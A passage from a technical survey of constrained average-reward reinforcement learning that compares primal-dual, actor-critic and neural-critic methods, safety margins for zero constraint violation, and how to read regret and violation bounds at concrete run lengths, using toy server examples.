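and the estimated advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the toy server tosses a coin at every step, and an epoch contains four usable visits to a short queue. The server used the fastest machine on two of them and then collected 5 and 6 units of utility. It spread the work on the other two and then collected 6 and 7. So V is 24/4 = 6, Q for the fastest machine is (5 + 6)/(4 × 0.5) = 5.5, and the estimated advantage of the fastest machine is −0.5.

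Each stretch must be long enough for the starting state to stop mattering, and each epoch must contain many visits to every state. Bai and colleagues therefore set

N = 4 t_mix log₂ T, H = 16 t_hit t_mix T^(2/5) (log₂ T)²

where t_mix is the mixing time and t_hit the hitting time, both maximised over all policies in the class. The operator has to know both. The hitting time is at least the number of states, so a single epoch for the ten-machine server would last more than 10²⁰ steps. A neural network can choose actions in states it has never seen, but this estimator can't judge those choices. Even the toy server, with a mixing time of 7 and a hitting time of 4, would need an epoch of about 500 million steps in a run of 100 million, so its policy would never change.

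### A biased estimate of the constraint

The multiplier update requires an estimate of the utility gain J_g. A simulator can provide an unbiased estimate in the discounted setting, but in a run without resets, each epoch starts in the state where the previous one ended, and that starting state biases the estimate.

For example, under the toy server's best policy for b = 0.5, the expected utility t steps after a long queue is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4ᵗ. The average over the first ten steps is about 0.417 instead of 0.5. If the server skips ten steps before averaging, the error falls below 0.0001. Bai and colleagues also skip the first N steps of each epoch. A small bias remains, so they had to extend the existing violation proofs, which assume an unbiased estimate.

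Bias does more harm than noise, as it does for the natural gradient under discounting. If the estimate of J_g is consistently too high, λ stays too low and the violation grows in proportion to T.

### Where the exponent 4/5 comes from

Let the multiplier's step size be η = T^(−x) and the epoch length be of order T^y, so that the number of updates, K, is of order T^(1−y). Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the average error per step has three parts:

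- Noise in the gradient estimates contributes T^(−y/2), which shrinks as epochs get longer.
- Changes in the multiplier contribute √η = T^(−x/2). Each change alters the objective, so progress on the old objective need not count as progress on the new one.
- The time the multiplier takes to reach the right level contributes 1/(ηK) = T^(x+y−1). This part affects only the violation.

A smaller η reduces the second part and increases the third, which is the trade-off between regret and violation described earlier. All three are equal when x = y and x/2 = 1 − 2x, so x = y = 2/5. The average error is then T^(−1/5), and multiplying by T gives

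Regret: T√ε_bias + T^(4/5)

Violation: κT√ε_bias + T^(4/5)

The number ε_bias measures the approximation error of the policy class. Without a constraint, the same approach gives regret of order T^(3/4), so the multiplier makes the rate worse.

These bounds cover the rewards and utilities the agent collects, not just the gains of its policies. As in the block method, the difference between what the agent collects and what the gain predicts over one epoch is the difference in bias between the first and last states. Each policy change also changes the bias function, which adds a small error. Bai and colleagues show that the parameters change slowly enough for these errors to total less than T^(4/5).

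Yu and colleagues attribute strong duality for parameterised policies to Bai and colleagues, who write that strong duality does not hold under general parameterisation. Bai and colleagues' proof uses duality for the unrestricted problem to separate regret from violation, and ε_bias accounts for the shortcomings of the policy class.

### An actor and a critic

In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) replace the search for repeated visits with a critic, a learned estimate of the value function. An outer loop updates the policy (the actor) and the multiplier K times. Before each update, one inner loop of H steps trains the critic, and then a second loop of H steps computes the natural policy gradient. One inner step may use several steps in the environment.

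The critic approximates the bias function by ⟨φ(s), u⟩, where φ(s) is a known feature vector and u a vector of weights. It keeps separate gains and weights for reward and utility. For utility, a single transition from s to s′ would change them as follows:

new J = J + cα₁ ( g(s,a) − J )

new u = u + α₁ δ φ(s), with δ = g(s,a) − J + ⟨φ(s′), u⟩ − ⟨φ(s), u⟩

Here α₁ is a step size and c is a positive constant. The temporal-difference error δ is how much better the transition turned out than the critic predicted. Suppose the toy server follows its best policy and the critic has the right gain, 0.5. The critic's only feature is 1 for a short queue and 0 for a long one, and its weight is also right, at 1.67. From a short queue, δ is 0.5 if the queue stays short (probability 0.7) and −1.17 if it becomes long (probability 0.3). The average is zero, so the weight stays the same apart from noise.

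The actor's inner loop uses δ as an estimate of the advantage. It starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w towards the natural gradient:

new w = w − α₂ [ F̂w − δ ∇log π(a|s) ]

where F̂ is the Fisher matrix estimated from the same transition. The algorithm does this for reward and utility, then updates the policy:

new θ = θ + α( w_r + λw_g )

It also corrects λ by the usual rule with step size η, using the critic's estimate of the utility gain.

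The critic learns from every transition, even one from a state the agent will never visit again. Unlike the method of Bai and colleagues, the algorithm also doesn't have to store an epoch's trajectory.

These changes alone would not give √T bounds. With α = η, the outer loop adds errors of order η and 1/(ηK) per step, which balance at η = 1/√K. Unconstrained methods usually make about √T updates with √T inner steps each, but here an average error of 1/√T requires K to be of order T, which leaves an almost constant number of steps for each update, however long the run. With so few steps, the starting state would normally bias every estimate.

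### The bias of a long average at the cost of a short one

Xu and colleagues avoid the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that randomises how long the agent collects data. Let x_j be the average of some quantity over the first 2ʲ steps, so that x₀ uses only the first step. For each inner step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a number Q that equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

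2. If 2^Q is at most a limit T_max, the agent takes 2^Q steps. The estimate is x₀ + 2^Q ( x_Q − x_{Q−1} ).

3. If 2^Q exceeds the limit, the agent takes one step and the estimate is x₀.

In the algorithm, the averaged quantity is an update direction for the critic or the actor. The utility gain gives a simpler example. Suppose that T_max = 8, the draw is Q = 2, and the next four steps give utilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so the estimate is

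1 + 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −1

No average utility in this example can be negative, so this estimate is clearly poor by itself. Its expected value, however, is almost right. The draw Q = j has probability 2⁻ʲ, which cancels the factor 2ʲ, so the expected estimate is

E[x₀] + E[x₁ − x₀] + E[x₂ − x₁] + E[x₃ − x₂] = E[x₃]

which is the expected average over eight steps. The expected number of steps is only

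½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ⅛ × 1 = 3.125

In general, if 2ᴸ is the largest power of 2 up to T_max, the estimator has the bias of an average over 2ᴸ steps but takes only L + 2⁻ᴸ steps on average. With T_max = 1,024, it takes about 10 steps on average. For the toy server starting from a long queue under its best policy, the estimator's bias is 0.0008. An ordinary average over ten steps has a bias of 0.083, about a hundred times as large.

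The drawback is a noisy estimate, whose mean squared error is of order t_mix log T_max and does not shrink as T_max grows, because the factor 2^Q magnifies the rare long draws. The convergence proof still works because it multiplies the squared error of the natural gradient by the small step size α.

The long draws matter more for a safety constraint than the expected values suggest. Suppose the inner loops make 200 million draws in total and T_max is 100 million. On average, the run then lasts about 5.2 billion steps and includes about three draws of 67 million steps each. The agent can't change its policy or multiplier during a draw. If its current policy misses the threshold by 0.25, as the alternating server does in every second block, one 67-million-step draw adds about 17 million to the violation, while the square root of the run length is only about 72,000.

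This is consistent with the theorems of Xu and colleagues, which bound the expected violation. The length of a draw doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, so a long draw can equally well fall on a policy with a surplus. But a bound on the expected value gives little assurance about any one run. An operator could limit the damage with a smaller T_max, but this would increase the bias.

### With and without the mixing time

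Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about the average of J_r* − J_r(π) and the average of b − J_g(π) over the K policies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both averages are at most

√ε_bias + √ε_app + 1/√T, if the operator knows t_mix and sets H to order t_mix²

√ε_bias + √ε_app + 1/T^(0.5−ε), if H = T^ε and T is at least of order t_mix^(2/ε)

Here ε_app is the critic's approximation error and ε is a small exponent that the operator chooses. The first rate matches the best possible rate for unconstrained problems.

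The mixing time matters because it limits the inner step sizes. An inner loop must make enough progress in H steps, so its step size has to be of order (log T)/H. But the noisy updates are stable only if the step size is below roughly 1/(t_mix² log T), so H must be at least of order t_mix², apart from logarithms. An operator who doesn't know t_mix can let H grow slowly with T until it is large enough.

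For the toy server's mixing time of 7 and ε = 0.1, T must be at least about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. With ε = 0.25, the minimum falls to about six million steps, but the error then shrinks only as T^(−1/4). The operator also can't tell whether T is large enough without at least an upper bound on t_mix.

Both versions also require lower bounds for the Fisher matrix and the critic's matrix to set the inner step sizes, and κ to set the cap on λ.

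### Transient and periodic states

Xu and colleagues assume an ergodic environment. Satheesh and Aggarwal extend the approach to unichain environments, which allow transient states and fixed cycles.

Multilevel Monte Carlo still works because it relies on averages, which can converge even when the state distribution does not. For example, the alternating light described earlier is red for exactly half of any even number of consecutive steps. Apart from random variation that averages out, the total utility over N steps under a fixed policy stays within one span of NJ_g, as in the block method. Satheesh and Aggarwal bound the bias function by the target time C_tar if the agent starts in the recurrent class, and by C = C_hit + C_tar otherwise, where C_hit is the entry time. The squared bias of the multilevel estimator is then of order C_tar²/T_max in the first case and C²/T_max in the second.

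Transient states cause a separate problem for the critic. Suppose one of its features is 1 while the server boots and 0 afterwards. An update during booting changes that feature's weight, but later data can't correct the weight because the feature is then always 0. Which states are transient may also depend on the policy, so the weights that long-run data can't determine may change from one policy update to the next.

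Satheesh and Aggarwal therefore start every epoch with a burn-in of B steps. The agent follows the new policy during these steps but doesn't learn from them. From any state, it enters the recurrent class within 2C_hit steps with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that it is still outside after B steps is at most about 2^(−B/(2C_hit)). There are about T/log T epochs, and a failure costs at most T, so failures add at most

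T² × 2^(−B/(2C_hit)) / log T

to the expected regret. With B just above 4C_hit log₂ T, this is less than 1. Satheesh and Aggarwal note that earlier unconstrained work used burn-ins of order √T, which would be too expensive with so many epochs.

The algorithm doesn't require a mixing time, but setting the burn-in length requires an upper bound on C_hit. If the entry time is 20 steps and the run lasts 100 million steps, each burn-in takes about 2,100 steps.

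Most of these burn-ins appear unnecessary under the theorem's assumptions. The gradient of log π(a|s) must be bounded for every state and action, so every policy in the class gives every action a positive probability. All the policies then allow the same transitions and have the same transient states. Once the agent enters the recurrent class, no later policy can take it out. A single burn-in of √T steps at the start of the run should therefore be enough. It would add at most √T to the regret and would not require a bound on C_hit, provided the run is long enough.

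The theorem uses step sizes of order 1/√T and inner loops of order log T. Leaving out logarithms, it gives

Regret: T( √ε_bias + √ε_app ) + C_tar² C √T

and the same bound for violation. In the printed theorem, the violation sum lacks a minus sign. Satheesh and Aggarwal write the constraint as J_c ≥ 0, so the sum of J_c that they print measures surplus. The quantity their argument bounds is the sum of −J_c, or b − J_g in the notation used here.

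The last term is large when the state space is large. Because C_tar is at least (n − 1)/2 for a recurrent class of n states, the factor C_tar² C grows at least as fast as n³. With 100 recurrent states, this factor is at least 120,000, and for the ten-machine server the bound is vacuous at any realistic run length. A mixing time need not grow with the number of states, so Xu and colleagues' result is more useful for large ergodic systems.

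Inner loops of order log T probably also require knowing these constants. The step size for the natural gradient is 8 log T divided by the product of H and the lower bound on the Fisher matrix, so with H of order log T it stays constant as T grows. The mean squared noise in the estimates, however, grows with C_tar² log T. By the stability argument above, H would have to be of order C_tar² (log T)², which again requires some knowledge of C_tar.

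### Critics that are neural networks

The critics above are linear in known features. In *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) use a neural network with several layers, each m units wide, as the critic and return to the ergodic assumption. After every inner step, the algorithm moves the network's weights back into a ball around their random starting values if they have left it.

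If the network is wide, it behaves almost linearly inside this ball. Its output is then close to its starting output plus a weighted sum of fixed features, where the features are the gradients of the output at the starting weights. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average reward gap and violation are at most

√ε_bias + √ε_app + T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)

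The last term is another approximation error. For a network of fixed width m, it adds Tm^(−1/4) to the regret, so the width has to grow with the length of the run, T. Satheesh and colleagues take m of order T. For a run of a million steps, each layer after the first would then have about 10¹² weights. A network 10,000 units wide leaves an average error of 0.1 per step, ignoring constants.

The theorem also does not cover feature learning, the main reason practitioners use deep networks. The features here barely change from their random starting values, so ε_app is the error of the linear approximation, not of the best network of that size.

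The rate is slower because moving the weights back into the ball is a nonlinear operation, which can turn noise in the weights into bias. Satheesh and colleagues can therefore bound the critic's squared bias only by its mean squared error, which is of order 1/H. The average error becomes about 1/√K + 1/√H, and since KH is about T, the best choice is K = H = √T.

*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) removes this obstacle by using multilevel Monte Carlo a second time, to randomise the number of critic training steps. The algorithm always trains one copy of the critic for H₀ steps. Depending on a random draw Q, it also trains two more copies, one for 2^Q H₀ steps and one for half as many, and adds 2^Q times the difference between their outputs to the first copy's output. The combined critic has the same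 bias as one trained for much longer. In a run of 100 million steps, H₀ is 74, and the combined critic needs an average of about 1,500 training steps per policy update to match the bias of a critic trained for 78 million steps.

This restores the average error of 1/√T, apart from approximation errors. The bound holds with high probability over the random starting weights and in expectation over everything afterwards. The network must still have width of order T, and Naskar and Aggarwal count only steps in the environment, not computation or memory. Their inner loop for the natural gradient takes order (log T)² steps, and its step size still depends on the lower bound for the Fisher matrix.

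The choice of K determines most of the differences between these methods. The table leaves out approximation errors, constants and logarithms.

| Method | Environment | Policy updates K | Multiplier step size η | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic | T^(3/5) | T^(−2/5) | T^(−1/5) |
| Xu and colleagues, t_mix known | Ergodic | T | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |
| Xu and colleagues, t_mix unknown | Ergodic | T^(1−ε) | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2+ε) |
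| Satheesh and Aggarwal | Unichain | T | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |
| Satheesh and colleagues, neural critic | Ergodic | T^(1/2) | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Naskar and Aggarwal, neural critic | Ergodic | T | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |

### Errors that more data does not remove

The two approximation errors come from different parts of the algorithm. The critic's error, ε_app, is the mean squared difference between a policy's true value function and the critic's approximation of it after unlimited training, for the worst policy in the class. The policy's error, ε_bias, is a bound on

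E[ ( w*·∇log π(a|s) − A_r(s,a) − λA_g(s,a) )² ]

that holds for every policy in the class and every λ from 0 to 2/κ. Here w* is the exact natural gradient at the current policy, and the expectation is over the states and actions of the best feasible policy. It is the square of the transfer error described earlier for discounted problems.

Both errors add constants to the average bounds, so they contribute T(√ε_bias + √ε_app) over T steps. If the square roots add up to 0.01, this linear term exceeds √T after 10,000 steps. A "√T guarantee" for these methods is therefore sublinear only if both errors are zero or shrink as the run gets longer. Otherwise, the agent may keep missing the threshold by a fixed amount per step, however long it runs.

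A variant of the toy server illustrates what ε_bias measures. Suppose that spreading the work no longer helps when the queue is short, because the next queue is short with probability 0.9 either way. The server should then spread the work only when the queue is long. But the policy has a single parameter, the probability p of using the fastest machine, which is the same regardless of queue length. At p = 0.5 and λ = 1, using the fastest machine is better than spreading by 0.4 when the queue is short and worse by 0.27 when it is long. The natural gradient fits both differences with one number, 0.18.

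With b = 0.7, the root-mean-square error under the best policy is 0.15. The true loss from using this policy class is similar, since its best feasible policy earns 0.73 per step and the best policy of any kind earns 0.92. But ε_bias must also cover larger multipliers. No policy in this example exceeds a utility of 0.75, so κ is at most 0.05 and λ can go up to 40. At λ = 40 the root-mean-square error is about 6, so the bound is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. A small Slater margin magnifies the approximation error even if the algorithm never uses such large multipliers.

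All four papers on constrained average-reward policy gradients that preceded Naskar and Aggarwal's work state that rich neural policies make ε_bias negligible, citing earlier theory. An operator can't readily check this for a particular problem, because the definition of ε_bias involves the best policy. The critic's error, ε_app, is easier to investigate, since the agent can compare the critic's predictions with what happens after it visits a state. But this test covers only the policies the agent has tried, while ε_app is a maximum over the whole policy class.

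### When the remaining assumptions fail

As with the discounted sample bounds, all these proofs require the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to stay above some μ > 0. Naskar and Aggarwal note that a tabular softmax policy, with one parameter per state held fixed, satisfies this if all action probabilities and long-run state frequencies stay above a fixed positive level. ε_bias is zero for a tabular policy, so the only remaining question is whether the algorithm can keep these probabilities and frequencies above that level.

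In the original toy server with b = 0.5, tossing a coin at every step earns 0.8 and keeps the queue short half the time, so it is as good as the deterministic policy described earlier. With b = 0.2, however, the constraint no longer binds, and the only optimal policy is to always use the fastest machine, which earns 1. A server that spreads the work at least 1 percent of the time earns at most 0.996. Yet with both approximation errors at zero, the theorems imply that the average reward approaches 1, which the policy can achieve only by leaving the region where the assumption holds.

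An operator can require the policy to stay partly random, but the approximation error must then include the lost reward. Choosing a smaller μ for a longer run doesn't help much, because the bounds contain inverse powers of μ. In Satheesh and Aggarwal's analysis, for example, the critic's error enters the squared error of the natural gradient as ε_app/μ².

The critic needs a similar condition. For a linear critic, Xu and colleagues require that, for every vector x of length 1,

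½ E[ ( ⟨φ(s), x⟩ − ⟨φ(s′), x⟩ )² ]

stays above a positive constant, where s and s′ are successive states in the long run. (They state this in an equivalent matrix form.) In other words, every weighted sum of the features must change noticeably from one step to the next. A critic with one feature per state fails this test, because giving all states the same weight produces a sum that never changes. Removing one of the features solves the problem. Satheesh and Aggarwal instead require the condition only for weights that long-run data can determine, which is a weaker assumption.

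An environment that changes slowly can satisfy the condition and still have poor constants. With a single feature that marks a short queue, the toy server's best policy gives a value of 0.15. If the queue changed between short and long only once in 1,000 steps, the value would be 0.0005. Some terms in Satheesh and Aggarwal's analysis contain the inverse fourth power of this value.

For a neural critic, the condition can't hold in every direction if the network has more weights than there are state–action pairs. Satheesh and colleagues nevertheless treat the critic's objective as strongly convex in their proof. Naskar and Aggarwal measure the critic's error from the solution with the smallest weights, which is well defined even when many sets of weights fit equally well.

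The policy class must also contain a policy with Slater margin κ, and the gradient of log π must be bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. Softmax policies with bounded features satisfy the smoothness condition. Gaussian policies need some form of clipping, because the gradient grows without bound as actions move away from the mean. The margin is harder to establish before learning starts. A safe fallback controller may exceed the threshold comfortably, but the assumption holds only if the parameterised class contains that controller or another policy with the same margin.

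## Setting a safety margin to bring violation to zero

The violation bounds so far grow with the length of the run. A designer can cancel this growth by having the agent learn with a slightly stricter threshold than the real one. The reward lost by doing so depends on the Slater margin κ, which also limits the multiplier in every primal-dual method, so an operator has to establish κ first.

### Why the multiplier never needs to exceed 1/κ

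Let π̄ be a policy that exceeds the threshold by κ. By strong duality, J_r* is the largest value that any policy can give the combined objective at the optimal multiplier λ*. The value for π̄ can't be larger, so

J_r* ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*( J_g(π̄) − b ) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*κ

Rearranging gives the limit stated in the first section:

λ* ≤ ( J_r* − J_r(π̄) )/κ ≤ 1/κ

The clipped block method needs a multiplier cap above λ* to separate violation from regret, and the usual cap of 2/κ provides this. With a cap of c/κ, the multiplier terms contribute at most (c/κ)√(HT) to the regret and c/(c − 1) × √(HT) to the violation. Raising c from 1.1 to 2 reduces the violation factor c/(c − 1) from 11 to 2. Raising c from 2 to 4 reduces it only to 1.33 and doubles the regret term. Ghosh and colleagues require the cap to be at least twice the optimal multiplier.

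The analysis still depends on κ when the multiplier has no cap. Triple-QA, the tabular algorithm with the T^(5/6) regret bound, has no cap, but Wei and colleagues prove that its multiplier stays below about 6/κ on average. This holds because a large multiplier makes the agent favour utility so strongly that the multiplier falls again.

### Getting κ wrong

Overestimating κ can make the constraint ineffective. Suppose a server has a normal mode with reward 1 and utility 0.5, and a careful mode with reward 0 and utility 0.6. With b = 0.55, the careful mode has a margin of κ = 0.05, and the best policy uses each mode half the time. The careful mode has the higher combined value only if

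0.6λ > 1 + 0.5λ, or λ > 10

The correct cap of 2/κ = 40 allows this. An operator who believed κ was 0.25 would set the cap to 8. The agent would then never use the careful mode, and the violation would reach 50,000 over a million steps.

Underestimating κ only weakens the regret bound, which is also weak when the true κ is tiny. For a run of a million steps and κ = 0.02, the (2/κ)T^(2/3) term in the clipped block method's regret bound equals T, so the bound is vacuous.

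An operator with a safe fallback policy can measure a lower bound on κ. If the toy server always spreads the work for 10,000 steps, its average utility will usually be within 0.02 of the true value, 0.75. With b = 0.5, a reasonable κ is then 0.23 minus any further allowance for bad luck.

### Learning with a stricter threshold

Tightening means running the same algorithm with threshold b + ε in place of b. To find out how much reward this costs, take the long-run visit frequencies x* of the best policy and x̄ of the policy with margin κ, and mix them:

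x = (1 − ε/κ) x* + (ε/κ) x̄

Gains are linear in visit frequencies, so the utility of the mixture is at least

(1 − ε/κ) b + (ε/κ)(b + κ) = b + ε

The mixture therefore meets the stricter threshold. Its reward is lower than J_r* by (ε/κ)( J_r* − J_r(π̄) ), which is at most ε/κ. The best policy for the stricter threshold earns at least as much reward as the mixture.

For the toy server with b = 0.5 and κ = 0.25, a margin of ε = 0.05 gives always spreading a weight of 0.2. The mixture has these frequencies:

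| Queue and choice | Best policy | Always spread | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fastest machine | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Short, spread | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Long, spread | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The server keeps the queue short 55 percent of the time, as required, by using the fastest machine with probability 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 when the queue is short. Mixing the action probabilities instead would make that probability 0.8, and the queue would be short only 53.6 percent of the time.

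The mixture earns 0.76 per step, 0.04 less than before. The general upper limit on this loss, ε/κ, is much higher, at 0.2, because it assumes that the safe policy earns nothing, while always spreading earns 0.6. Duality also gives a lower limit on the loss, λ*ε, because raising the threshold by ε lowers every policy's combined objective by λ*ε. For the server this is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so no policy can meet the stricter threshold with a smaller loss.

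### How large the margin has to be

Suppose an algorithm's violation, measured against the threshold it was given, is at most 5√T. With threshold b + ε, this means

Σ ( b + ε − g(s_t,a_t) ) ≤ 5√T, so Σ ( b − g(s_t,a_t) ) ≤ 5√T − εT

The right side is zero when ε = 5/√T. For a run of a million steps, the original bound on violation is 5,000 and ε is 0.005. If κ = 0.1, the reward loss is at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05 per step, or 50,000 over the run. That is 50√T, so regret is still of order √T. But if the regret bound was 5√T without the margin, it is 55√T with it.

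The stricter problem also has a smaller Slater margin, κ − ε. Ghosh and colleagues require ε to be at most κ/2 and raise the cap on the multiplier from 2/κ to 4/κ. Because ε shrinks as T grows, the limit on ε sets a minimum run length, which is much longer for methods with slower rates. The table keeps κ = 0.1 and a constant of 5.

| Violation bound | Margin ε | Shortest run with ε ≤ κ/2 |
|---|---|---|
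| 5T^(1/2) | 5T^(−1/2) | 10,000 steps |
| 5T^(2/3) | 5T^(−1/3) | 1 million steps |
| 5T^(3/4) | 5T^(−1/4) | 100 million steps |
| 5T^(5/6) | 5T^(−1/6) | 1 trillion steps |

Ghosh and colleagues' formula for ε contains an unspecified absolute constant, so an operator can't calculate the margin from the published theorem.

### Tabular methods with zero violation

Triple-QA keeps a running total Z of the amount by which utility has missed the stricter threshold. After each stretch of T^(2/3) steps, it applies the rule

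new Z = max( 0, Z + b + ε − average estimated utility )

and uses a multiple of Z as the multiplier. It estimates discounted values with γ = 1 − T^(−1/6) and stores no transition probabilities. Wei and colleagues prove regret of order T^(5/6) and zero violation for ergodic environments, both in expectation.

The margin is 9 × span × √(SAι)/T^(1/6), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ι is a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires T to be at least

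( 18 × span × √(SAι)/κ )⁶

Here "span" is the largest span of the best policies for a range of stricter thresholds, or 1, whichever is larger. For the toy server it is 2.5, and the minimum run is about 10²⁵ steps. Wei and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a grid of 100 squares with obstacles, where it quickly learned to keep the collision rate below the limit. No feasible simulation is long enough for the theorem to apply, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

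A method that estimates the transition probabilities needs far less data. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) introduces UC-CURL, which looks for the best policy under the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. UC-CURL's margin at step t is proportional to √(log t / t), so the designer doesn't have to know T to set it. The regret is of order √T/κ, and the total violation stays below a constant.

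UC-CURL has a condition on κ as well. Without a known minimum run length, κ must exceed a number that is always greater than 1, which is impossible when utility lies between 0 and 1. If the agent knows that the run will last at least T steps, the condition becomes

κ > S × τ × √( A log T / T )

for a single linear constraint, where τ is the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy. For the toy server, τ is 10 and the condition holds from about 150,000 steps.

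Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a queue for 100,000 steps each. Larger margins reduced both violation and reward. The algorithm normally replaces its policy only when the visits to some state–action pair have doubled, and it keeps the old margin until then. When the researchers updated the policy at every step instead, the margin shrank sooner, and both reward and violation rose.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* reports the same rates, √T regret and zero violation, for a posterior-sampling method. Posterior sampling draws transition probabilities at random from the agent's current beliefs and plans with them, so it doesn't have to search for the most favourable ones. Yu and colleagues report that Chen, Jain and Luo also have an algorithm for ergodic tabular problems, with √T regret and a violation that is constant up to logarithmic factors.

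### Linear models and the extra assumption

For linear models, Ghosh and colleagues apply tightening to all three of their algorithms. The epoch method needs no new assumption, because uniform mixing already ensures that every policy has a constant gain and a long-run distribution. With high probability, the violation is zero once T is large enough, and regret remains of order √T.

The epoch method was tested on a wireless transmitter that could hold nine packets and had to keep its average queue at three or fewer. With ε = 0.01, the average violation fell quickly at first and then approached zero slowly over 500,000 steps.

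For the joint search and the block method, which don't assume mixing, Ghosh and colleagues also assume that every stationary policy has a constant gain and a long-run distribution. Regret then stays at √T for the joint search and T^(3/4) for the block method. But the added assumption excludes many weakly communicating environments, including any where an agent can choose to stay in either of two rooms forever.

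A safety margin can invalidate a guarantee that assumes an optimal stationary policy, as a variant of the two-room problem shows. Staying in room 2 now earns a reward of 1 and a utility of 0.5, staying in room 1 earns a utility of 1 and no reward, and moving earns nothing. With b = 0.5, the best policy is to go to room 2 and stay there. Its gain is the same from either room, and κ is 0.5. If a safety margin ε raises b to 0.5 + ε, the agent must spend some time in room 1, and it does better the less often it moves. No stationary policy is then optimal, however small ε is.

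The strong duality theorem of Yu and colleagues implies that ε/κ still limits the reward loss in any weakly communicating problem with finitely many states and actions. Their clipped block method should therefore reach zero violation with ε of order T^(−1/3), provided the problem with the stricter constraint also has an optimal stationary policy with constant gain and known spans. They don't state this result themselves.

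Recent work on the average criterion has improved the rates without reaching zero violation. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues published a comparison of methods alongside their state-augmentation algorithm, and it lists zero violation only for Triple-QA and UC-CURL.

With resets, researchers have proved more. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a stricter threshold to obtain strict feasibility in episodic problems. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) satisfies the constraint in every episode, including the first, by mixing the learned policy with a safe one. Suppose the cost limit is 4 per episode, the safe policy costs 2, and the worst possible cost is 10. The agent knows nothing about the learned policy at first, so it assumes a cost of 10 and uses the safe policy with probability

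(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75

Once the data show that the learned policy has a cost of at most 5, this probability can fall to 1/3. The constraint holds on average over the random choice of policy. An agent without resets can't use this method directly, because the learned policy may leave it in a state from which the safe policy takes a long time to recover.

### Violations that a zero total allows

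The guarantee of zero violation covers only the sum, in which surpluses offset shortfalls. In the example with ε = 0.005, suppose the original bound holds throughout the run, so that the violation after t steps is at most 5√t − 0.005t. This limit rises to 1,250 at step 250,000 and returns to zero only at the last step. An operator who stopped the run a quarter of the way through could be left with a substantial violation.

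A shrinking margin gives better protection during the run. With a margin of 2.5/√t, the sum of the margins grows like 5√t, which matches the bound on violation. Early on, however, this margin would be larger than the problem allows. If the designer caps it at κ/2 = 0.05, it stays there until step 2,500, when the bound on violation is 250 and the margins add up to only 125. The difference of 125 stays constant from then on. UC-CURL also has a constant left over, and Agarwal and colleagues say that zero violation should be read as a constant total, because an agent can still violate the constraint early in learning.

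A margin doesn't prevent oscillation either. If the alternating server from the first section learned with a threshold of 0.505, it could still keep the queue short only a quarter of the time in about every second block, so the stricter measure, which doesn't count surpluses, would grow in proportion to T.

Guarantees that hold only in expectation, such as Triple-QA's, also don't bound how far a single run can deviate from the average. Over a million steps, the toy server's total utility has a standard deviation of about 760 under its best policy. If the expected violation is exactly zero, about half of all runs end with a positive violation. For 99 percent of runs to end with a violation at or below zero, the operator would need an additional margin of about 0.0018 per step.

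### Errors that the margin must cover

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* makes explicit what a margin has to absorb. When an algorithm plans with a stricter threshold b′, the utility gain of its final policy is at least

b′ − (optimisation error) − (estimation error) − (discounting error)

The margin b′ − b must therefore be at least the sum of the three errors. All three shrink with more data or computation, so the margin can shrink too.

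Approximation error doesn't shrink as T grows. Suppose the limits of the policy class and the critic add up to 0.01 per step to the violation. With a margin of 0.005, violation can still reach 5,000 over a million steps, and a margin that shrinks with T eventually becomes too small to cover any such error. Adding a fixed 0.01 to the margin solves the problem, but if κ is 0.1, it can reduce reward by up to 0.1 per step for as long as the agent runs, so regret grows in proportion to T. If the error exceeds κ, the margin it requires may make the stricter problem infeasible.

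All this assumes that the operator knows an upper bound on the approximation error before learning starts, but such a bound is rarely available for a neural network. The operator can still track the cumulative violation and increase ε if that violation keeps rising, but the theorems above cover only margins set by a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal and colleagues leave adjusting the margin during learning to future work.

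## Working out what a bound says at a given run length

Most theorems in this field state bounds only up to constant and logarithmic factors, but an operator planning a run of a million steps needs a number. Setting every omitted factor to 1 gives a first estimate, though this usually makes the bound look better than it is. The figures below are calculated this way except where noted.

In the running example, the best policy's reward and utility spans are both 5, the Slater margin κ is 0.1, there are d = 10 features, and the threshold b is 0.5.

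### When a bound becomes informative

For the clipped block method of Yu and colleagues, the first step is to compute the range parameter:

ζ = 5 + (2/0.1) × 5 = 105

The regret bound is then

125 T^(2/3) + 106 ( √(1000T) + 100 T^(1/3) )

For T = 1 million steps, the three terms are 1.25 million, 3.35 million and 1.06 million, or about 5.7 million in total. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1 million and the bound is vacuous. The bound falls below T at about 39 million steps and below 0.1T at about 8.5 billion.

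The bound is named for its T^(2/3) term, but that term isn't the largest until about 370 million steps. Before that, the number of features matters more. With d = 20, the bound wouldn't fall below T until about 200 million steps.

The margin κ matters about as much. The bound would fall below T at about 10 million steps if κ were 0.2 and at about 170 million if κ were 0.05.

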